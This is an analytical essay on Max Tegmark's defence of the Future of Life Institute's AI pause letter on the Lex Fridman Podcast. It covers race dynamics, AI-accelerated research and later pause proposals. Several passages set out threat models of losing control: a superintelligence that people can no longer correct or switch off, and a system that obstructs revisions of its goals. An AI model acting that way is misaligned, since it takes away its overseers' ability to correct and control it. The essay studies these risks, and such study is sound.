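# Max Tegmark's defence of the AI pause letter on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode 371, April 2023)

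## The letter and the interview

On 13 April 2023 the Lex Fridman Podcast released an interview of nearly three hours with Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark defended the institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He argued that competition had trapped the labs in a race that no lab could leave on its own, and that everyone would lose, including the winner. The labs did not pause during the six months that followed.

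Tegmark, a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made his name in cosmology. He has written more than two hundred technical papers, according to the American radio programme Science Friday, and his work on the clustering of galaxies shared first prize in *Science* magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" for 2003. AI became his second field. His popular book *Life 3.0* (2017) described what might happen once machines match and then surpass human intelligence, and by 2023 he was both campaigning and doing AI research at MIT.

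Tegmark campaigns through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. FLI has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe. Before the letter, it had drawn up the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that many researchers endorsed in 2017, and had backed the European Union's AI Act and arms control for autonomous weapons. In 2025 it went further than the letter, asking in a statement with more than 134,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

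### GPT-4 and the basic terms

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and in doing so learns to answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. FLI proposed to interrupt only training, the learning stage, when thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months before anyone can use the finished model.

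Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. FLI defined it more strictly, as a system that rivals humanity's best at almost any task. Superintelligence means a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In March 2023 most researchers did not consider GPT-4 to be AGI, but a team at Microsoft had just published a paper about it titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. FLI cited that paper in the letter as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people.

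Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. It is hard because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that developers write line by line, so they have to find out afterwards how the model behaves. Tegmark feared that if a very capable system turned out to be misaligned, people would lose control of it, meaning that they could no longer correct it or switch it off.

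### What FLI asked for

In the short letter, FLI argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that labs were racing to build stronger ones that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. FLI asked whether society should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, take over even the fulfilling jobs, and perhaps replace humans altogether. It said such choices should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Developers, it argued, should build powerful systems only when there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and the larger the possible effects, the stronger the reasons should be.

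This rule matters most because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that the next model was safe enough to build. Ordinarily, a regulator would have to show that it was dangerous.

FLI called on all AI labs to halt at once, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The protocols were to be strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

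FLI added a list of things for developers and policymakers to work on in parallel:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

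Six months is a short time for all of that. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded that the coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and presented the pause as a way to channel political will. Someone who read only the letter could easily miss this. FLI also did not name anyone who would decide that the protocols were good enough for training to resume.

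The threshold was also loose, because it was unclear what made one model "more powerful" than another. FLI wrote in its FAQ that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some limit. It gave no number, and outsiders would have struggled to supply one because OpenAI had left GPT-4's training computation out of its technical report. A limit on computation also misses progress that comes from better methods, so a lab could in principle have stayed under the limit and still trained something stronger than GPT-4. Tegmark himself thought such progress important. He told Fridman that small fixes to the design of current models could bring large gains, according to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made summary of much of the episode.

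### What FLI did not ask for

Press reports tended to make the request sound broader than it was. Fortune (2023), for instance, described a moratorium on "the development of advanced A.I. systems", which could cover almost anything a large lab does. The Future of Life Institute had written in the letter that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. In the FAQ, it also ruled out a general ban on AI research and development, and any ban on using systems already on the market.

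Under the proposed pause, OpenAI could have gone on selling access to GPT-4. Companies and universities that trained smaller models would not have been affected, since FLI was addressing "a very small pool of actors" with the means to go beyond GPT-4. FLI wanted those few to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy.

People often credit Tegmark with writing the letter. The headline of a Semafor news interview with him, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), calls him its author, but the article says only that he helped lead the effort. FLI says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to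 sign.

### The episode

The interview was Tegmark's third on the podcast. He had been Fridman's first guest, in 2018, as Fridman recalled when introducing their second conversation, *Max Tegmark* (episode 155). The third, Fridman's *Max Tegmark* (2023), is episode 371 and is subtitled "The Case for Halting AI Development".

Fridman had released two other long interviews about AI shortly before this one. The first, on 25 March, was with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The second, on 30 March, was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. Tegmark's position lay between theirs. He shared much of Yudkowsky's alarm, but he spoke warmly of the people who ran the labs and thought they would welcome a pause if all of them had to observe it.

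The subtitle describes only part of what the two men talked about. The Lex Fridman Podcast publishes an outline with a starting time for each chapter, and the lengths in minutes and seconds follow from it:

| Chapter | Length |
|---|---|
| Introduction | 7:34 |
| Intelligent alien civilizations | 12:24 |
| Life 3.0 and superintelligent AI | 11:27 |
| Open letter to pause Giant AI Experiments | 25:07 |
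| Maintaining control | 28:50 |
| Regulation | 10:50 |
| Job automation | 9:15 |
| Elon Musk | 21:42 |
| Open source | 6:30 |
| How AI may kill all humans | 10:31 |
| Consciousness | 9:22 |
| Nuclear winter | 10:28 |
| Questions for AGI | about 9:00 |

One 25-minute chapter, about a seventh of the interview, is about the letter. The chapters on control and regulation are directly relevant to it and bring the total to roughly 65 minutes. Job automation, open source and the ways AI might kill people add another 26, for a little over half the interview. Consciousness and nuclear winter take up 20 minutes between them, and the opening discussion of alien civilisations takes 12.

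The episode's chapter titles are only a rough guide to its content. Tegmark used the discussion of aliens, for example, to make a point about AI. He thinks that humanity may well be alone in the observable universe, and that the first alien minds people meet will be ones they have built. Still, his case for a six-month pause is fairly short, and much of the rest of the three-hour interview covers his wider view of life and technology.

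These times are for the audio version, which lasts two hours and 53 minutes. The video is about five minutes shorter. Almost all of the difference is in the introduction, according to the video timestamps reproduced by VoiceRank, so the chapter on the letter begins at 31:25 in the audio and at 25:47 in the video.

### The number of signatures and the date of the recording

Fridman said in his introduction that more than 50,000 people had signed the letter. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the number at more than 30,000, and the counter on the letter's page has since reached 31,810. A running total should not fall by a third, so the higher figure most likely included names that nobody had yet checked. FLI had similar trouble from the start, when someone shared the letter on social media while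 it was still under embargo and people added names that did not belong there, some of them maliciously. By 31 March FLI said it had tightened its checks. It does not seem to have explained the 50,000, so this remains an inference, but 31,810 is the figure to use.

In September FLI described the signatories as experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders, but the page invites any visitor to sign, so the total may include people outside those groups. According to the FAQ, over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors signed in the first days, which gives a better idea of how many signatories had professional standing.

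The recording date is less certain. According to one listener's forum summary, the interview was recorded a few hours before FLI published the letter, but the publication date is also unclear. The letter is dated 22 March, and FLI counted its six months from then. The press covered it a week later, on 29 March, when Fortune reported more than 1,100 signatories.

The conversation rules out the earlier date. Video Highlight records that the two men discussed a *New York Times* essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critic Tristan Harris, published on 24 March. They also discussed a recent post in which Elon Musk argued that paid Twitter accounts were needed to keep out bots, which sounds like one he wrote on 27 March. If so, they met between 27 March and the release on 13 April. They could have met on 28 March, just before the news broke, or in early April. Fridman's mention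 of 50,000 signatures in his introduction does not settle the date, since podcast hosts commonly record their introductions after the interview.

The question therefore remains open, and it affects how to interpret Tegmark's answers. If the forum summary is right, he was replying to objections he expected, before most of the criticism was published, so his silence about a particular critic is not significant.

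## Why Tegmark called the race suicidal

Tegmark's claim that everyone would lose the race rests on the competition between labs and the danger they all face from a system that nobody can control. The labs needed outside pressure before they could pause because they were competing, but they might welcome that pressure because they share the danger.

### Moloch

Tegmark called the competitive trap Moloch, after a Canaanite god that the Bible associates with human sacrifice. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the name its modern sense in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. It now means a situation in which each competitor acts sensibly, given what the others are doing, but all end up worse off than if they had held back together.

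Tegmark gave Fridman everyday examples of competitive pressure. Each fishing crew gains by catching more, until no fish are left. Influencers who use beauty filters pressure others to use them too. A social media company with a less manipulative algorithm would have lost revenue to its competitors. He thought the heads of the AI labs were in the same position. He considered them idealistic, but any who slowed down alone would fall behind, and shareholders could then replace them with someone more willing to race. He thought public pressure on the whole industry would make it easier for all of them to slow down at once.

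Tegmark thought Moloch could be beaten. Most people have enough compassion to hold back from violence, gossip exposes cheats in a small community, and courts deal with cheating between strangers. In *Moloch*, a blog post written three days after the episode came out, Miessler (2023) listed gossip, the legal system and regulation as Tegmark's "anti-molochs". For AI, Tegmark wanted guard rails, safety rules that would bind all competing developers equally. Companies would still compete, but not by taking risks that their competitors would have to match.

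Recent events at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fit this account. In an essay on 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Less than two months later, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate does not show that he ignored his own advice. These events would also fit a company that simply preferred to race. A lab trapped in the race would behave like one that wanted to race until somebody offered a joint pause, so it is hard to test whether Moloch is the cause.

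### From arms race to suicide race

Tegmark called the race to build AGI "a suicide race" because he thought that no person or group could stay in control of AGI, so no company or country would gain an advantage by getting there first. Other kinds of harmful competition can still benefit the winner. The crew that fishes hardest does better than the others for a while, and the country that wins an arms race gains power over its enemies.

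Miessler treated the two ideas as one, defining Moloch as a race in which everyone loses as soon as someone wins. The ideas are better kept separate because they call for different remedies, as an example with two labs can show. Each lab chooses whether to pause or race, and a higher number is better for that lab. The numbers are illustrative and are not Tegmark's.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
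|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B pauses, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause would not help much unless somebody enforced it, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

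Now suppose that any racing, whether by one lab or both, carries a chance *p* of a disaster that leaves each lab with −100 instead of its usual payoff. If the other lab pauses, a lab can expect 4(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 4 − 104*p*, from racing and 3 from pausing. Racing is therefore the worse choice even when disaster is unlikely, as long as *p* is above 1/104, or about 1%.

But if the other lab is racing, the danger remains even if this one pauses. A lab can then expect 2 − 102*p* from racing and 1 − 101*p* from pausing, so racing is better by 1 − *p*, which is positive unless disaster is certain. If both labs believe in the danger, a joint pause is stable because neither would want to break it. But their belief does not bring about a pause, since each can keep racing because the other is.

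The labs lack confidence in each other. With these payoffs and a 2% risk of disaster, a lab does better to pause if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that the other will. At a 5% risk, an 18% chance is enough. This is a good argument for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) demand that the pause be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. Labs that share Tegmark's fear mainly need to see what the others are doing. But a lab that puts the risk below 1% is still in a prisoner's dilemma and would need an enforceable rule.

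The example also assumes that a second racing lab adds no danger. If each racing lab added its own independent chance *p* of disaster, a lab that stopped alone would make everyone safer, including itself. Once *p* passed 1/102, again about 1%, pausing would be the better choice whatever the other lab did. So a lab leader who fears disaster but keeps racing has to believe that stopping alone would achieve very little, usually because someone else would build the same system anyway.

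The argument then depends on how large the risk is. Tegmark thought it was large for three reasons: AI would soon improve too fast for people to stay in control, any single goal does harm if a system pursues it without limit, and people tend to fare badly when nobody needs them.

### How soon people might lose control

Tegmark expected AI to speed up its own development. Fridman told him that, with an AI coding assistant, he felt about a year away from programming five to ten times faster. Tegmark replied that if this was typical, and coding became five times faster, the next generation of tools would arrive in a fifth of the time and then help build their successors. He compared this to a population explosion, in which two people become four and four become eight. He expected intelligence to grow in the same way until the laws of physics limited it, so he wanted something like the controls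 that stop a nuclear reactor from running away.

He also worried about how people would use the models. He considered GPT-4 an oracle, a system that answers questions without taking action. But OpenAI let other companies connect their software to it, so anyone could write a program that queried GPT-4 for its next step, carried out that step, and queried it again.

Tegmark's "five times" is too high. Suppose that coding is half the work of developing a new model, and that the rest is choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If coding becomes five times as fast, development takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of the original time, which makes it only 1.67 times as fast. Coding ten times as fast would raise that to 1.82, and even instant coding would only double the speed. A runaway process would need AI to speed up the other half as well.

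Fridman's estimate was also only an impression, and programmers are poor judges of how much AI tools speed them up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in a trial that early-2025 tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers, who believed they had worked faster. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer tools seemed to be speeding programmers up, but METR no longer considered its trial method reliable enough to say by how much.

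Evidence from inside a lab is more favourable to Tegmark. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

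These figures are uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still took the report very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. The similarity to the 1.67 in the coding example is a coincidence. Progress also depends on computing power, so AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by more than 1.7 times. All the group's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even the forecaster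 who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, as Tegmark expected, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but called that extrapolation naive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The main dispute is about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times the computing power available for research to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. A lab whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli calculated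 that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

If Tadepalli is right, limiting computing power for research would slow the feedback loop considerably. The pause proposed in FLI's letter would still have allowed much of that research, since labs could have kept running smaller experiments.

AI's judgement also lags behind its coding. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. In its original figures, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated those figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The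 models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure depends heavily on what the company counts as leading.

Tegmark's argument about speed looks much stronger now than it did in April 2023, when many sceptics thought AGI was distant. But rapid progress does not by itself mean a loss of control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 2026 models was low, even though the reviewers thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. A very capable system poses the danger Tegmark feared only if it pursues the wrong goal and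 people cannot correct it.

### Pursuing one goal without limit

Tegmark told Fridman about a mathematical proof that blindly pursuing one goal eventually makes things worse. He compared it to setting off in slightly the wrong direction. Someone who walks towards a town 100 kilometres away, but 10 degrees off course, gets within about 17 kilometres of it. If they keep walking, they move away again, and after 197 kilometres they are as far from the town as when they started.

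Tegmark was probably referring to the proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). It matches his description, and Hadfield-Menell was by then his colleague at MIT.

In their model, a person cares about several things but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can get more of one thing only by giving up some of another. It gains nothing from the things its goal leaves out, so it keeps giving them up for even tiny improvements in the rest.

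Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on it, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The total is 16. The designers then tell the system to increase revenue and engagement only:

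| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first everyone is better off. But nothing makes the system stop at the best point, and by the end its designers are worse off than if they had never switched it on.

The loss is small here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. In the general theorem it has no limit: the person's welfare eventually falls below any level one cares to name. This requires several assumptions:

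- The goal leaves out something the person cares about, and it never changes.
- The robot pushes its goal as far as the world allows.
- At least one of the neglected things can fall very low.
- A large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad.

The last of these is a loose version of a mathematical condition called compactness. It holds, for example, when each further gain in a good thing is worth less relative to what it takes to achieve, given a few technical conditions.

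Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot leaves unchanged everything its goal does not mention, progress towards the goal is real progress. The person can also keep revising the goal so that it always covers what matters most at the time. This works as long as the robot does not waste resources, obstruct the revisions or change the world faster than people can react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on limiting how hard a system pursues a flawed goal. Tegmark praised research by Stuart Russell on machines that remain unsure of their goals and keep asking people what they want.

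The theorem describes what happens when people set an incomplete goal and then cannot, or do not, change it, so it does not prove that they will lose control of AI. The need to change goals makes Tegmark's point about speed more important, because people have less time to revise a system's goals if it improves faster than they can study it.

How closely real AI resembles the robot is also debatable. Developers train a language model for a limited time, test it, and correct some of its faults in the next version. This is more like revising the robot's goal than leaving it alone forever, although the difference is smaller when a system works for long periods without supervision.

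Tegmark, who studied economics before physics, saw the same process in capitalism. He argued that companies pursuing profit made the economy more efficient at first, but as they grew more powerful they damaged the environment and gained influence over their own regulators. The comparison works well in one respect, because laws against pollution revise a company's goal, and a company that captures its regulator can obstruct that revision. But governments have often succeeded in passing such laws, so the history of capitalism is also evidence that people can correct a powerful system while it is running.

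### People who are no longer needed

Tegmark's remaining argument, about power, was that groups have usually fared badly when others no longer needed them. His example was the horse, which people kept in huge numbers until cars replaced it. He feared the same would happen to most humans once machines could do their work more cheaply. He noted that automation had already reached jobs people enjoy, such as journalism and programming, and said he would rather have automated the jobs nobody wants.

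Organised labour is a closer parallel from human history. Strikes helped workers win higher pay and shorter hours because employers needed their labour. If a company can run its factory or office with machines, a strike costs it nothing. Workers could still vote, but they would have lost one of the main ways ordinary people have put pressure on the powerful.

Horses are a weaker comparison than workers because horses never owned property, voted or wrote laws. Families, pensions and courts protect many people whose work nobody needs, such as children and the retired. It is unclear whether that protection would last if hardly anyone's work were needed, since today it depends on taxes from people who work.

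It also doesn't follow from this argument that everyone loses. If people stay in control of AI, its owners could become enormously rich while everyone else loses their bargaining power. That would be bad for most people, but the race would have a winner, and a lab leader who expected to win would have a selfish reason to carry on.

The owners lose too, but only if the machines no longer need them either. Tegmark had this case in mind when he asked whether it would have been clever of the Neanderthals to create *Homo sapiens*. He pointed out that humans have driven many species to extinction by destroying their habitats, usually without meaning to. A superintelligence might do the same to its makers, but only if they could no longer stop it.

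## The objections to a pause and his answers

Someone could agree with Tegmark about the danger and still oppose a pause. A pause might let China take the lead, the labs might ignore it, six months might be too short to achieve anything, or the labs might need to release models early to learn how to make them safe. Tegmark answered all four objections in the interview, some more convincingly than others.

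### China would catch up

Whoever has the most capable AI may gain a large economic and military advantage. An American law or public campaign can restrain OpenAI and Google, but not a lab in Beijing. If only the American labs stopped, America would give up its lead without becoming safer, because the dangerous system would still be built a little later, in a country where the public has even less say over it.

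Tegmark said that FLI had chosen six months because China could not catch up in that time. He was probably right. Baidu, the Chinese search company, did not claim to have matched GPT-4 until October 2023, a few weeks after the six months would have ended.

But this answer supports only a short pause, and the American lead has since looked small. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, a little over four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American labs were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A six-month pause by American labs alone would use up at least half of a lead that size, and a two-year pause would leave them at least a year behind.

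This assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace. If they depend on copying the leader, they would slow down when the leader stops. One commenter on that post guessed that Chinese labs had begun to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

To defend a longer pause, Tegmark needed his other answer, that the Chinese government also fears losing control. He told Albergotti in September 2023 that lobbyists exaggerated the China problem to prevent regulation, and that China had cracked down on its technology companies more than America had. He expected each government to restrain its own companies first, out of self-interest, and then negotiate with the others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war.

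He developed the argument in late 2025 in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the recording, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark distinguished two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools it can control. The other, the suicide race, is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He thought China would compete hard for dominance but would never let its companies build one.

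Tegmark supported this with a story Elon Musk had told him about meeting senior Chinese officials in spring 2023. Musk warned them that if anyone in China built a superintelligence, it would end up running the country, and Tegmark said that China introduced its first AI regulations within about a month. The dates do not fit this account well, because China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, weeks before Musk visited Beijing at the end of May. The rules are good evidence that Beijing will restrain its AI companies, but because they deal mostly with content and public services, they are weak evidence that it shares Tegmark's fear of losing control to a superintelligence.

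A bigger problem is that the two races may be hard to tell apart. A better tool for programming or research is also a step towards superintelligence. Tegmark told Albergotti that the labs were driving towards a cliff in thick fog, so nobody knew where the edge was. A government that feared the cliff could keep driving for a long time if it thought the edge was far away.

Ball did not rely much on China in his reply. He called Chinese dominance a bad outcome, but he most feared that a small group would end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else with little power. He thought a licensing system would make that more likely. He also doubted that countries would cooperate well enough to enforce a ban.

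In spring 2026 the newsletter Pekingnology reported that two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, had joined Tegmark at a Capitol Hill discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. It also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US and Chinese governments were considering AI as a topic for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. This interest in talks is still far from a pause that each side could verify.

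Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so China would probably have to take part. The group wants a pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that America is serious. If negotiations failed, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

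Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he does want to slow down, and he thinks America has room for some caution. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei supports three bills to hold China back, including one on chip security. If the bills worked, America would have a longer lead and could slow down for longer.

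### No lab would stop

A lab that pauses alone may lose out to the labs that continue, a point Tegmark himself made when discussing Moloch. He hoped that public pressure on all the labs at once would help their leaders justify a pause to shareholders.

Tegmark told Fridman that biologists had paused in a similar way in the 1970s, despite the lot of money to be made, because they feared losing control over what happened to the human species. He added that China had later jailed a scientist who cloned humans, which he took as a sign that the Chinese government also cared about control.

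Both examples need correcting. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried mainly that altered microbes might escape and spread disease. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast episode about the meeting, presents it as the first time scientists stopped to consider where their work might lead.

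The jailed scientist was almost certainly He Jiankui. He edited the genes of human embryos rather than cloning anyone, and in 2018 announced the birth of twin girls. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the time of Tegmark's interview he had been free for about a year.

The 1970s pause partly supports Tegmark's case. It lasted about seven months, the scientists used it to write rules, and a large industry grew up afterwards. But most of the people who stopped were academics, who had no customers to lose. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. According to the *Make People Better podcast*, He Jiankui was setting up a company when the twins were born. But China could jail him without harming an established industry. Neither case involved rich companies giving up work on their main product.

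The AI labs' own behaviour is a better test, and none of the major ones paused in 2023. OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 in April, as Altman said in reply to the letter, but it was following its own schedule. By the autumn, Google was preparing Gemini and OpenAI was adding image features to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*.

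Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. This is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which he had presented the letter as a source of the pressure that would let all the labs stop together. FLI had asked for a pause so that experts could write safety standards, but Tegmark now said that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause", because labs would have to wait until their models met them. This plan was more realistic, since a lab can ignore a letter more easily than a legal standard.

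In November 2026 Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. In the same essay he called halting or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

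Tegmark had said that shareholders would punish a leader who slowed down alone. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day, less than two weeks after the company had sold shares to the public, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked Amodei's proposals for rules that would also bind competitors, or thought that six weeks did not matter much.

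The pause probably did little for safety. Lifland's group calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thought this figure slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the lab loses little progress. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had merely described an ordinary gap between training runs as a safety measure. Others pointed out that it had also moved researchers to safety work. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in such a close race. He may be right about the commercial cost, in which case a lab that pauses alone would give up a lot for what may be a tiny gain in safety.

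OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed limits that all developers would stay within until they could understand and monitor AI better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, liked the idea but warned that labs could game the measure. Pachocki's plan is the sort of joint slowdown Tegmark had expected lab leaders to welcome, but so far it is only a proposal.

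### Six months is too short

Governments usually take years to write and pass rules on a new technology, and nobody expected researchers to solve alignment by September 2023. The labs would also have kept buying chips and collecting ideas during the pause. When it ended, they could have made up much of the lost time with a larger training run.

Tegmark admitted safety research and policy had moved more slowly than he had hoped. But he said experts outside the companies already had good ideas for guardrails and could work them out quickly. He thought policymakers would then be fairly easy to persuade.

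Tegmark was right that drafting policy would be the easy part. FLI had already listed auditing, certification and dedicated regulators in the letter. In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law that included risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. Persuading policymakers was much harder. Amodei was still asking for that law more than three and a half years after the letter, and Lotz notes that American states have led on regulation, rather than the federal government.

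Forecasters have also estimated how much time short delays would gain. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how long each waiting period would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a 15% cap on the share of computing power that labs spend on making AI more capable.

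| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months to fully automated AI research (Lifland) |
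| 15% cap on computing power | 1 year to the "intelligence explosion" (Larsen and Dean) |

These are rough figures from people who expect AI to improve extremely fast, and nobody in the table modelled FLI's pause, which would have stopped larger training runs at every lab. But the figures suggest that a pause achieves little if most research continues. Gould and Bostock point out that during a waiting period researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

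People disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Larsen and Dean think one year would probably be too short, and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement. FLI had made a similar case for its six-month pause.

### Making AI prove that it is safe

Tegmark hoped that, in the long term, an AI would have to prove mathematically that people could trust it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, because a short program can confirm line by line that each step follows from the ones before, even in a very long proof. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI far more intelligent than they are, as long as they trusted the checker.

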